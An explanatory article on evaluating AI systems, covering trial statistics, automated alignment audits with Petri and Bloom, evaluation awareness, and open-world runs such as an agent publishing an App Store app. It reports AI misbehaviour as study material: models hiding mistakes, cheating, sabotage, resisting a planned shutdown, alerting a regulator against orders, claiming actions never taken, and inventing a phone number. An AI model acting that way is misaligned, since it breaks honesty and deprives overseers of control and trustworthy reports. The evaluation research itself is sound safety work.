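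Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters, made no difference or more than doubled it.

The interval is this wide because it depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio like this is approximately

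√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

where *a* and *b* are the successes in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. With four and five successes, 1/*a* and 1/*b* are 0.25 and 0.20, while the terms for group size are only about 0.01 each. The result is 0.65, which means an interval that stretches by a factor of about 3.6 in each direction. If just two more people with language models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

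Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 14 and 31 people would have succeeded, and the interval would have extended only a factor of 1.7 either side of the estimated ratio. Given the success rate actually seen without the models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

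Intermediate outcomes recover some of the information lost in the main result, where a person who nearly finished and one who never began both count as failures, even though the models might have affected how far each got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the trial's five tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. An ordinal regression avoids counting the same progress repeatedly by treating the furthest step each person reached as a single outcome on an ordered scale. It gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

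Hong and colleagues used another statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This doesn't conflict with the estimate of 0.79 for the whole core sequence, which is much less precise. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The interval is also wide enough that both no benefit and a doubling of the chance of success are plausible.

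Partial progress is also a less direct measure of what the evaluator wants to know. If AI helps people start a job but they still get stuck at the same hard step as everyone else, counting completed steps will show a benefit even though no more people finish. In METR's review of code by project maintainers, changes that were close to mergeable still weren't merged. Evaluators can limit this problem by choosing the intermediate outcomes before the trial and reporting final success alongside them. A larger pilot would also help them choose tasks that more people can finish.

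### When the models are out of date

Trials take months to run and often longer to publish. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. New models came out during the last weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, and the participants with access to language models received them too. Keeping only the original models would have given a cleaner comparison, but people outside the laboratory were already replacing those models. The trial's result is therefore an average over the models that people had that summer.

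Whether an old result still holds for newer models depends on what caused it. In the medical trial, the models alone already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have added at most about five percentage points. The loss occurred in the conversations with users. To reduce it, a newer model would need to ask better questions and make its main advice harder to miss, and testing whether it does would take a new trial with people. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't assume that users will benefit. METR's first trial is a weaker guide to the present, because developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time correcting its code, and more dependable models would reduce that time.

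The comparison group also goes out of date. METR let developers in its no-AI condition use search engines, even ones that used AI behind the scenes, while Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search results. Bean and colleagues let their controls use whatever they normally would. Given the same instruction today, many controls would probably ask a chatbot, and the trial would compare one chatbot with another. An evaluator who repeats a trial can reuse its scenarios and scoring, but should also include one of the old models as a comparison. If people do better with the old model than they did the first time, that improvement comes from the people or their surroundings, and the evaluator should not credit it to the new model.

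## Alignment tests run by automated auditors

An alignment test gives a model an opportunity to deceive, sabotage or overstep its instructions, and records whether the model takes it. Randomised trials measure what people get done with an AI system, but before the invoice firm gives an agent access to its ledger, it also needs to know what the agent does when nobody is checking, such as whether it would hide a mistake or pay a bill without the required approval.

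Realism matters more in alignment tests than in tests of ability. A model that suspects a test might report a mistake it would hide in real use, whereas a model that can't reconcile a ledger will fail even if it knows the ledger is fake. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, threatens the validity of results without making them less repeatable. A model that recognizes every test and behaves well each time will get the same excellent score on every repetition, but that score is poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

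### How a Petri audit works

Researchers who build such situations by hand can cover only a few behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that gives most of the work to language models. If the invoice firm used it to find out whether an agent hides mistakes, an audit would run like this:

1. The firm writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of the scenario. For example, the agent discovers that it paid a supplier twice last month, and its manager is about to ask for a summary of payments.
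2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a situation for the target, which is the model under test. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and invents tools, such as a ledger search and an email program.
3. The auditor plays the manager and simulates the tools. When the target searches the ledger, the auditor makes up the entries it finds.
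4. The auditor adapts to the target. If the target admits the double payment at once, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, which creates a second branch.
5. A third model, the judge, picks out quotations from the transcript as evidence and scores the target from 1 to 10 on many dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
6. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

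Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes that independence from any AI developer will make the results more credible. An add-on called Dish now runs the model being tested inside its real scaffold. According to Meridian Labs, the model receives the same system prompt and tool definitions as in normal use, so the auditor has less to invent.

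Petri's scores depend on the mix of seeds, which the seed writers choose. If half of the seeds tempt the target to deceive somebody, the average deception score will be higher than if a tenth do. This means the scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use, so Anthropic advises comparing models with each other instead of interpreting a single model's score.

### From one behaviour to many scenarios

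Petri is mainly for discovering unexpected behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-stage tool for estimating how often a known behaviour occurs. A model first interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out how it might appear. The model then writes many scenarios that could elicit the behaviour, and acts them out with the target, simulating both the user and the tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

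Bloom is now an extension of Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, it writes seeds and scoring criteria from a description of the behaviour, then Petri's auditor runs the conversations and its judge scores them. The judge also scores evaluation awareness and the realism of the scenario, so researchers can set aside conversations that looked staged.

To check the original version, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with theirs, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. If a judge scored every transcript two points too low, the rank correlation would stay the same, but the elicitation rate could change a lot. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting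 the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two extremes. Both Claude models had an advantage because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

The other check used ten models with known quirks. For each quirk, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed a model to behave oddly, for example by flattering users, and tested whether Bloom scored it higher than the same model without the instruction. Bloom did so for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and in the transcripts the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences in open behaviour, but weaker evidence about deception, because a model that follows an instruction to flatter has no reason to hide the flattery.

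### Every target gets a different test

An automated auditor can follow up an evasive answer or try a different temptation, whereas a fixed test would end at the target's first refusal. This widens coverage, but two targets given the same seed have different conversations, so difficulty doesn't cancel out of the ranking as it does when all targets attempt the same tasks.

Suppose two agents behave identically, each hiding a mistake in 5% of low-pressure conversations and 25% of high-pressure ones. If the auditor puts the first agent under high pressure in half of its conversations and the second in a fifth, it will record hidden mistakes in 15% and 9% of conversations, respectively. Running more audits wouldn't remove this difference.

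The choice of auditor can also make a large difference. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 as auditor barely drew out a quirk that made a model increasingly peppy. The altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher under other auditors. In another experiment, they ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when judging, and varied how much reasoning the evaluator model did. The rankings had a concordance of only 0.38, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always the least biased.

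Evaluators can restore some of the lost standardisation:

- **Fixed seeds** give every target the same mix of scenarios, so that one target doesn't get mostly tempting situations and another mostly harmless ones. The auditor still improvises the details.
- **Repeated runs** average out that improvisation and show how large its effect is. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some nearly always produced the behaviour and others almost never did. Scores varied most in the scenarios between these extremes, where one run is a poor guide to the next.
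- **Shared openings** start every target from the same messages. The conversations diverge only after the target's first response, so the differences are more likely to come from the target.

Bloom also supports identical single-message tests, but these can't show what a model does under continued pressure.

Audit results also need to account for the number of branches. If a model misbehaves in 5% of branches and the branches are independent, an audit with eight branches has a 34% chance of containing at least one bad one. Reporting the worst branch helps show what a model can do, but it makes a target with more branches look worse, just as more attempts make a coding agent look better under pass@*k*.

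### A silent model may still have noticed

Many evaluators measure evaluation awareness by looking for suspicion that the target states, often in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions before the target sees them, and seeds revised to include more concrete background. On Claude models, together they reduced voiced awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. Anthropic expected unvoiced awareness to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

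*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by giving a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking it which is the audit. This measure doesn't rely on the tested model's unprompted remarks. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so perfectly realistic audits would have a win rate of about 50%. In tests for cheating on programming tasks, the win rate was 4.6% for ordinary Petri audits and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

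Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further by using the target model as a critic. The auditor drafts its next action, a separate copy of the target points out what looks artificial, and the auditor revises the draft. A copy of the target then chooses the most realistic version. The table compares ordinary audits with audits that used four parallel drafts and two rounds of revision, on 149 seeds:

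| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, revised audit | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

Each target model judged how realistic its own audits were, and some models are better than others at recognizing a test. The table therefore shows that revision helped every target, but not which target had the most realistic audits.

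In a variant with 11 rounds of revision, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for voiced awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%. But when Opus 4.7 saw an audit next to a real conversation, it still picked out the audit 89% of the time. Spotting a fake in a side-by-side comparison is easier than noticing one in the middle of a job, so this doesn't prove that the model knew during the audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat voiced awareness as a lower bound and the ability to tell the transcripts apart as closer to an upper bound. These bounds are so far apart that they barely narrow down how aware Opus 4.7 was of being tested.

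The human check on voiced awareness is also incomplete. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge's scores matched their labels better when it scored one dimension at a time. They chose only transcripts that at least one version of the judge had flagged, so the comparison can reveal false alarms and cases that only some versions caught, but not suspicion that every version missed. They didn't check the win rates or the scores for concerning behaviour against human labels.

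Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as evaluations, and that it was most suspicious of harmful requests. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, the models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in about 1% of cases. A realistic test should raise suspicion as often as comparable real conversations do, and that rate may be above zero.

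Some scenarios are suspicious because of their premise. In one of Kissane and colleagues' tests, a model learns of its planned shutdown and gets a chance to prevent it. Using real prompts and code left the win rate near 0%. A more detailed and plausible scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it only to 19.3%. Removing the shutdown could make the test more believable, but the evaluator could then no longer test how the model reacts to one.

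### Realism changes the temptation too

More realistic tests have not consistently revealed more bad behaviour, as they would if awareness of being tested always made models behave better. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. They also cite work on Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues (2026), in which measured sabotage dropped to almost zero when the environment was more realistic and the auditor nudged the agent less. Because both changed at once, the earlier sabotage may have been partly a response to the nudging.

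One scenario shows how a score can fall without the model becoming safer. GPT-5.5 monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it finds evidence of falsified reports, and a director orders it to stand down. When it then finds that another false report is about to go out, it alerts the regulator against orders. In the revised audit, the power station has not breached any limit, nobody orders the model to stand down, and the manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one authorised alert and leaves the rest to management. The revised scenario is more believable, but it doesn't test the model under the conditions that led it to disobey.

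Revision also made audits drift from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, the average score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the drift to the critic. GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the seed's specific aim in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic in GPT-5.5's audits on ten seeds prone to drift, the audits followed their seeds better. A model that criticises its own audit therefore influences which test it gets, so evaluators comparing models should consider using the same critic for all of them. Drift doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lower score for concerning behaviour, though, because the score fell by about as much in audits that followed the seed closely.

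Claude Opus 4.8's increase came partly from long jobs with many tools, where the model sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. Ordinary audits of the same scenarios were too short and simple for this to happen. The more realistic test covered behaviour that the simpler one missed, which improves content validity whether or not the model detected that it was being tested.

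### Starting from real conversations

An auditor that invents a user has to imitate how people write, but evaluators can avoid this by taking the opening from a real conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the first messages from 50 real sessions with a coding agent and had the auditor simulate the rest. They compared each simulation with the real session on the same task, so the topic could no longer reveal which one was the audit. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither Dish nor revision by a critic achieved a win rate above 20%. These models could usually recognise the simulated files and tool results, even when the opening request was real.

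Williams and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI take conversations from OpenAI's products, remove identifying details, cut each one short and have a new model write the next response. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that the rate of evaluation awareness in these tests was close to the rate in normal use of the products. They also describe a related method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), who replay the record of a real agent's work and add a test request at the end. This method comes close to the realism of genuine conversations.

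The production-based method could improve both reliability and validity. Every candidate model continues the same conversations, which makes the comparison fair. If the conversations are a random sample of real use, the results also estimate how often users would encounter a behaviour, unlike Petri's scores.

A model may still be able to tell that a replayed conversation is a test even if it shows awareness of being tested no more often than in normal use, particularly if awareness is measured from the text it writes. The earlier turns also come from an older model, so the new one has to continue a conversation that it might have handled differently. Once the new model has responded, no real user can reply, so any further turns must be simulated. Past conversations may also contain few of the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an agent with powers that no earlier product had.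 Production data are therefore best for estimating how often familiar problems occur, but evaluators still need invented scenarios to test for dangers that users haven't yet met.

### Psychologists as a check on the scenarios

Somebody also has to judge whether a scenario tests the tendency it is meant to test. Dong, Feng and colleagues (May 2026) had psychologists do this for *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark that measures which values an agent favours when two conflict, such as loyalty and fairness. They had first given four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found that a model's priorities could differ sharply between the two, so a questionnaire about values may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

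The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. A program runs each environment, so the tools follow the same rules for every agent instead of depending on an auditor's improvisation. Each task has two reference solutions, one for each value, and a rubric that describes what an agent would do if it followed either value. A model judge scores the agent's whole record against the rubric.

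Language models drafted the environments, tasks and rubrics, and psychologists reviewed them. The psychologists checked, among other things, that each task's scenario was plausible, that the conflict was real but not stated openly, and that the two values would lead to visibly different behaviour. They repaired or rewrote tasks that failed. Their review provides content evidence from people who know the construct, which a comparison between two model judges can't provide.

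A panel's average rating is more reliable than one psychologist's because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that real differences between tasks make up half of the variance in one person's ratings, which gives a reliability of 0.5. If three people rate every task and their errors are independent, averaging leaves the real differences unchanged but cuts the error variance to a third:

reliability of the average = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75

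The reliability of 0.75 applies only to tasks that all three psychologists rate. When one psychologist vets a task alone, the reliability is still 0.5. Three psychologists trained in the same theory might also share a mistake, such as approving a scenario that psychologists from another school would reject. A scenario that seems plausible to people can also still look like a test to a model.

A ranking of agents can also be unreliable even when the tasks are good. On one set of moral values, the average scores of the 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27, so modest errors could change the order.

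### Rare behaviour and real bystanders

Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, which makes its rate hard to estimate. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran agents with access to the live internet, and the agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14% if the runs are independent.

Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be if all the runs were independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 122 runs came from about a dozen scenarios with ten runs each, and that outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. The runs would then give about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 22%. Adding new scenarios would narrow it more than repeating the old ones.

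The problem is worse for rarer behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, there is an 89% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 122 runs. Yet an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month would do it about ten times a month. Even if all 122 runs were clean, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Running thousands of simulated audits helps find rare harmful behavior, but even a judge that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge flags every harmful run and 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 runs with ten harmful ones, it would flag about 110, and only about 9% of those would be harmful. People therefore have to read the flagged transcripts before anyone reports a rate of harmful behavior.

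Evaluators can also use scenarios that make the behaviour more likely, as Petri and Bloom do. If an agent hides a mistake in 10% of tempting scenarios, and one real job in 500 offers a similar temptation, it would hide a mistake in about one real job in 5,000. The audit provides the 10% figure, but the frequency of real temptations has to come from records of real use. The estimate holds only if the model responds to real temptations as it does to simulated ones.

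Live tests avoid some of that guesswork, but an unsanctioned action on the live internet can affect people who never agreed to take part. In Petri, an email to a regulator reaches nobody, because the auditor simulates both the email program and the reply. Quadrupling the institute's 122 runs would roughly halve the width of the interval, but at the same rate, about 40 runs would include unsanctioned actions instead of ten. Evaluators can reduce the danger by giving agents copies of real websites and having a person approve anything that leaves the test network. However, these restrictions make the test somewhat less realistic, and an agent may notice them.

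## Single long tasks in the open world

The AI Security Institute could afford 122 runs on the live internet, but when a single run takes days and costs thousands of dollars, an evaluator may have to settle for one or two. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that such runs, which they call open-world evaluations, can still reveal things about AI agents that benchmarks miss.

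Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark scores can be too high, because a task precise enough for a program to mark is also precise enough for developers to train a model on. They think scores can also be too low, because agents fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Evaluators can't step in on hundreds of benchmark tasks, but if they watch one long run, they can solve the CAPTCHA by hand and see how far the agent gets. A single run can also have a much larger budget. For example, an engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler.

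Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to recognise an open-world evaluation:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on one another.
- There is only one task, or few enough for people to study each one closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
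- Evaluators judge the run mainly by reading the logs, the record of everything the agent did, and not by an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria. The compiler project ran in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that people followed closely.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a "genuine tradeoff" between open-world evaluations and benchmarks. Open-world evaluations improve construct validity because the agent does the real task, but they lose most of a benchmark's reproducibility and standardisation, and with them the ability to compare agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept this loss because they think standardisation is part of what limits the validity of benchmarks for the most capable agents.

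### An app for breathing exercises

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy, and the difficult part was the bureaucracy. The agent had to sign the app with the right certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's questionnaires and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts.

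To succeed, the agent had to get the app into the store. The team also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated interventions required by Apple's rules or the test equipment from those the agent should have avoided.

The team did two dry runs to find faults in the scaffold before the real run. It stopped both dry runs before submitting an app, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50.

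Kapoor and colleagues told the agent it was being tested. They thought a capable model would probably notice anyway. Disclosing the test also let them explain that unnecessary requests for help would count against the agent, but that it could freely hand over things like CAPTCHAs. They argue that evaluation awareness doesn't undermine a test of ability like this one.

The agent took 45 minutes to write and submit an app for breathing exercises, which Apple approved ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's requirements, such as having a person confirm a sign-in, or from a crash of the OpenClaw software. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details the team had already given it, then found a stored access key and carried on.

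Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, and nobody noticed until a later reading of the logs. Neither the success rule nor the count of interventions revealed this, because Apple approved the app and no person stepped in. Inventing the number even kept the intervention count down. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged it, since they told the agent that requests for help could count against it. Telling the agent about the test therefore doesn't weaken the claim that it can publish an app, but it does weaken any claim about how honestly the agent would behave in ordinary use.

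The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the team had set the agent to do every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent began to use cheaper subagents and shorter notes without being prompted, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. The total is a poor estimate of what it costs an agent to publish an app because it depends heavily on how often the agent checks for a reply.

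### What one success proves

The run shows that an agent can get an app into the App Store with very little help. That was enough for Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted to give early warning. They told Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps by the thousand. A spammer doesn't need a reliable agent, because even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the agent's work would cost $250 for each published app.

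A software firm that wanted to hand its submissions to such an agent would need to know the agent's success rate, but one run gives almost no information about it. With one success in one attempt, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so Kapoor and colleagues couldn't see how the agent would respond to a rejection, which is a difficult part of the job. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors, so approval doesn't prove that the work was good.

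Single runs are even worse for ranking agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each tries it once. There is only a 48% chance that the better agent succeeds and the other fails, which would rank them correctly. There is a 44% chance that they tie and an 8% chance that the worse agent ranks higher.

The main obstacle to more runs here was the burden on Apple's reviewers, not money. The $1,000 would have paid for 40 apps at $25 each, but they would then have had to deal with 40 trivial apps. Submissions to a real company have to remain rare, but an evaluator could repeat the earlier steps as often as the budget allowed and measure a success rate for those.

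### Research questions with no public answer

A single failure is weaker evidence about an agent's ability than a single success, because the agent might have succeeded on another try or with a better scaffold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had to interpret two failures in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors were asked to review it as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

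The method avoids problems with two other ways of testing AI research. Benchmarks mostly ask agents to improve a known metric, so the agent never has to decide what evidence would settle a question. Developers have also sent AI-written papers to ordinary blind peer review, but reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

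The first question, from the Personas paper, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, from the TabPFN paper, asked for an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is becoming less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw for up to six days, with $3,000 for its own use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors rejected both papers:

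| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Kirgis and colleagues record three interventions, all of which helped the agents. They worked around a fault in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were hard to follow.

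Before the runs, twelve of the coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%. If each paper had a 30% chance, both would still have been rejected 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

### Reading the logs for causes

The logs provide more evidence than the two verdicts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on them. Both agents began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early attempts, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It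 then argued that no alarm of the kind it had been looking for could work better than simpler methods, and kept to this conclusion for the rest of the run.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

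These details make bad luck a less convincing explanation, because the agents had time, money and repeated warnings and still didn't change course. If a server had failed on the last day instead, a second run might well have gone better. The design may have contributed, since the agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

People who read logs can also find what they expect to find. The coauthors' predictions offer a partial check on this. Ten of 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and the log readers found such shortcuts. But nine of 11 also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, and instead the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves. So at least on the engineering, the readers' findings contradicted what most of the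 team expected.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the failures as a lack of judgement and creativity, while some of the coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief. An outside reader can confirm from the logs that an agent stopped exploring after five hours, but cannot tell from them which of these descriptions is right.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the TabPFN question, using OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new, although it found realistic data, which the first agent had mostly done without. Because the failures recurred with a different scaffold, OpenClaw is less likely to have caused them. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first had left most of its money unused. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor awareness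 of resources. The label fits both, but it is easy to confirm because it covers opposite mistakes. They give no scores from the original authors for this run.

Neither model was the strongest available. Anthropic had limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in AI research, so the team couldn't use it. The two cases are therefore good evidence of how these agents failed on these questions, but weak evidence of the best any agent could do.

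### Judges who have their own answer

The original authors were probably better informed but less impartial than ordinary reviewers. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, recognised that the alarm it proposed was either an existing method or part of another one. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tested don't help. A reviewer with a few hours and no experience of the problem could easily have missed both points.

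David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, commented that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper". That point included searching for new personas automatically, which the agent's instructions hadn't mentioned. Africa marked this as a side comment that he wouldn't include in a review, so it may not have affected the score. The comment still shows how naturally an expert compares someone else's answer with his own.

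The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they are coauthors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, another author of the TabPFN paper, is on the core team that ran the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. They tried to limit the effect by including coauthors who disagree with them and by giving the agents generous budgets. For future studies, Kapoor and Narayanan want the core team to include people with opposing views.

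However, the most serious criticisms don't depend on preferring one approach. Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no such signal could work, which is a mistake whatever the right answer is. The agents' AI reviewer, which had no answer of its own to defend, raised many of the same points. It was milder than the experts, mostly giving a weak reject where they gave a reject or a strong reject. The experts may have been harsher because they knew more or because they were attached to their own work.

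Outside specialists could help to separate the two by reviewing the same papers without knowing who wrote them. The original authors could also review another human team's attempt at their question, as a baseline. When METR did something similar with code, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Without that baseline, nobody knows how the original authors would have scored a competent human rival, although most reviewers would probably have failed papers this weak.

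### A shop that changed between phases

Repeating an open-world evaluation doesn't necessarily show whether agents have improved, because evaluators tend to change several things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and the agent had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money, partly because, as Anthropic later recounted, employees persuaded the agent to sell metal cubes at a loss.

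In the second phase the shop made a weekly profit. By then Anthropic and Andon Labs had switched to newer models, expanded to several locations, and added a second AI agent to supervise the shopkeeper by setting goals and approving strategies. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because the model, the supervision and the business had all changed, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Running the old model for a month under the new arrangements would have helped separate these effects, but it would have meant giving a real shop to an agent that everyone expected to do worse.

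In a third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let it hire people. This is a new test with the same theme, so the shop's profits won't be comparable with those of an office fridge.

### Checking a run that nobody can repeat

Outsiders can't rerun CRUX's experiment exactly. Apple may have changed its review process since the team's warning, and a new agent could find the published account of the first attempt online. Unpublished research questions have a similar weakness. They stop being a clean test once the papers appear, so other evaluators need new papers to reuse the method. Outsiders can still check whether the evaluators described the original run correctly.

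Anyone can look up the invented phone number in the published CRUX logs, recount the interventions or search for mistakes that the team overlooked. A search can still miss things, because the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Logs also can't always be made public. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original paper was still unpublished, so for now outsiders can fully check only the other case.

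Writing the success rule before the run stops evaluators from choosing a flattering one afterwards. People disagreed sharply about the C compiler because its maker hadn't said clearly what the project was meant to show. The project was impressive as evidence that agents can work on one program for two weeks, but much less impressive as a compiler someone might want to use. CRUX avoided this ambiguity because its rule was whether the app was in the store.

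A rule can also be too vague to settle the result, even if evaluators write it in advance. Kirgis and colleagues had a second, lower bar, which an agent could meet by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or by impressing the reviewer. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and some minor findings, but didn't think the agents had answered the questions. Fair-minded readers could disagree about whether that meets the bar.

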